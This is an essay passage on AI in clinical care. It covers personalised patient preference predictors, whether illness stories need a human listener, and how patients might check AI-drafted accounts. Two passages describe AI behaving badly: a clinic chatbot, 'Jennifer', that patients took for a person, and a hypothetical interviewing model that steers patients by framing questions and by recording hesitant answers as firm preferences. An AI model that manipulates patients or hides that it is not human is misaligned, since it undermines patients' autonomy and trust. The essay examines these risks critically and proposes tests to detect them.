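A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't answer questions, so doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their representatives answered the same hypothetical questions separately. The representatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, and discussing the subject beforehand did not make them more accurate.

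Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a person's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that what most 70-year-old men want is the wrong kind of evidence for what one particular man wants. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. Relatives and doctors could then ask it whether the patient would have wanted a ventilator. Earp and colleagues argue that its answers would be more accurate than the original predictor's and closer to the patient's own values and reasons.

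Some evidence suggests that detailed personal material helps language models represent people accurately. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then tried to answer survey questions as each person would. It matched their answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics reached 71%. The questions were about social attitudes, though, and an interview designed to cover someone's life is better material than old emails.

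Evidence on treatment choices is thinner. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient Treatment Preferences*, a conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), addressed the accuracy and feasibility of such predictions. A single accuracy figure could also mislead. If 80 out of 100 people would refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, a program that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 80% of the time. That is higher than the relatives' 68%, but the program would be wrong about everyone who wanted the ventilator. A fair test of the P4 would therefore report its accuracy separately for people whose wishes are unusual, because they have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

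Several objections would remain even if the P4 were accurate. People's writings may be out of date or written to impress, and few mention ventilators. Healthy people also tend to underestimate life with a disability, so a model trained on a healthy man's messages could repeat fears he would have lost after a year in a wheelchair. Developers could give more weight to recent material, but someone who falls ill suddenly will have written nothing since. Relatives face the same problem when they try to remember what the patient used to say.

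A philosophical objection is that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting their decision, and a prediction isn't a decision. Supporters can reply that the patient can no longer decide, and that a relative's answer is a prediction too. That seems right, but a daughter can also explain how she knows, and the rest of the family can challenge her. A language model can produce fluent reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not have influenced the prediction.

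Earp and colleagues present the P4 mainly as a way to help relatives, who often agonise over such choices. But it could also put pressure on them, because a daughter who disagrees with the probability it gives may feel she has to justify herself. Consent would partly address the worry about privacy. Someone who is still well could choose the material it uses, question the model about various illnesses and correct its answers. The P4 would then resemble an advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes ahead of time, and its authority would come as much from the person's corrections as from the algorithm.

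### Does a listener have to be human?

Defenders of illness stories might accept that a machine's record is accurate but still object that nobody listened. In *Artificiell narrativ medicin*, Sundemo and Blease (2024) ask whether a story needs a conscious listener. They begin with functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a suitable machine could be a conscious listener. They think it unlikely that current AI systems are conscious, so for now they ask what patients would lose by telling their stories to a machine that isn't.

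Listening has practical purposes, such as reaching a diagnosis and comforting the patient, and AI might achieve these. Some patients may also value knowing that a conscious being has heard them. But the benefit may come from the patient's belief that the listener is conscious, whether or not that belief is true.

Experiments show that people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect how heard they feel. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people felt more heard by replies from AI than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when told that a reply came from AI. An unlabelled chatbot might therefore comfort patients most, which would make it tempting to deceive them about what they are talking to.

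Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, describe a patient who had exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic about appointments and prescriptions. When she arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. Campos and colleagues ask whether discomfort in such cases comes from being misled or from having formed a bond with something that isn't a person. Labelling the chatbot clearly would end the deception, but it wouldn't help a patient who wanted a human relationship.

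Campos does not oppose the technology. When his elderly father had a severe rash and faced a wait of months for a dermatologist, Campos used several chatbots to interpret the medical records and explain a plan in Portuguese. He checked their suggestions with medical professionals, and the rash improved greatly within ten days. He still argues that people need to decide which parts of care should remain human, even where software offers a plausible substitute. He cites a review in which patients and their carers valued empathy, respect for their individuality, a bond with the clinician, involvement in decisions, good communication, and patience and commitment.

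Software could support clear communication without being conscious. Commitment is harder for software, because a doctor who remembers a patient's fear can change an appointment, argue with a colleague or sit with him before an operation, and he can hold her to what she promised. The case for a human listener is strongest when a patient wants someone to share responsibility for what happens next, and weaker when he only wants accurate information to reach the right department.

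Sundemo and Blease suggest letting AI handle sore throats and sprained ankles while people listen to patients with cancer, heart attacks or severe depression. This would use scarce time sensibly, but nobody can always tell in advance which appointments will matter. Ms Lambert, for example, told her doctor about her son's feet at a routine visit. With any such division of work, patients would need an easy way to ask for a person.

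### When the model shapes the answer

A model that interviews patients could also influence what they say they want. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions in a later survey also shifted towards it.

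A model could influence a patient's answers in similar ways during a clinical interview. It could ask the student with epilepsy, "How much would you miss driving?" or "How much would you miss thinking clearly?", and each question would make one loss more vivid. It could then summarise his hesitant answer as a firm preference, which he might accept because it sounds better than what he said. If developers trained the model to raise patients' scores or reduce costs, it could learn to do these things without anyone intending it.

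Doctors influence patients too, and the Emanuels' deliberative model even encourages them to argue for healthier values. But one popular language model could push everyone towards the same values, whereas different doctors favour different ones. Patients may also not realise that they are being influenced.

Hospitals could test whether the order of the options affects patients' answers by varying it at random. If 60% of patients preferred clear thinking when the model mentioned it first and only 45% did when it came second, the order would be changing some patients' answers. The model could also ask an open question and save the patient's exact words before offering a summary. A clinician could then see whether a preference came from the patient or appeared only after the model suggested it.

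### Letting patients correct the account

Most of these disputes depend on judgements that the patient is best placed to make. *Artificial Intelligence in Patient Narrative Interventions*, a blog post by Chen for the *BMJ*'s publisher, proposes that a person listen while AI drafts the story, and that patient and clinician review the draft together before it goes into the record. Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which the patient's original words, kept with consent, can be checked before the system deletes them. Keeping recordings for longer would allow more corrections but increase the risk of leaks and commercial use.

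Researchers could turn these proposals into a test by recording real consultations and having an AI scribe and a trained person each write an account from the same recording. Patients would read both without knowing which was which, mark anything that was wrong, missing or not what they meant, and say which faults mattered to them. If 20% of patients found an important fault only in the AI's account and 10% only in the person's, a study of about 230 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

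Some patients will approve anything that looks official. With patients' general consent, researchers could insert a known mistake into some accounts, see how often patients noticed it, and remove it afterwards. The study would also need to include people with strong accents, speech problems or little schooling, and to have someone read the accounts aloud to those who wanted it.

Researchers would need to follow up the corrections. If the grandfather added that his grandchildren no longer stay because he is afraid of collapsing in front of them, researchers would check whether this appeared in his next note, whether any code or score changed, and whether the software suggested something different, such as teaching the family what to do in an emergency. A correction that appeared only in the transcript would meet only the weakest standard of preservation.

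If patients usually recognised themselves in the accounts and their corrections changed their care, it would be hard to argue that a language model can't record a story faithfully. Some patients might still wish they had told their story to a person, and researchers should ask about that separately, because counting errors wouldn't reveal it.
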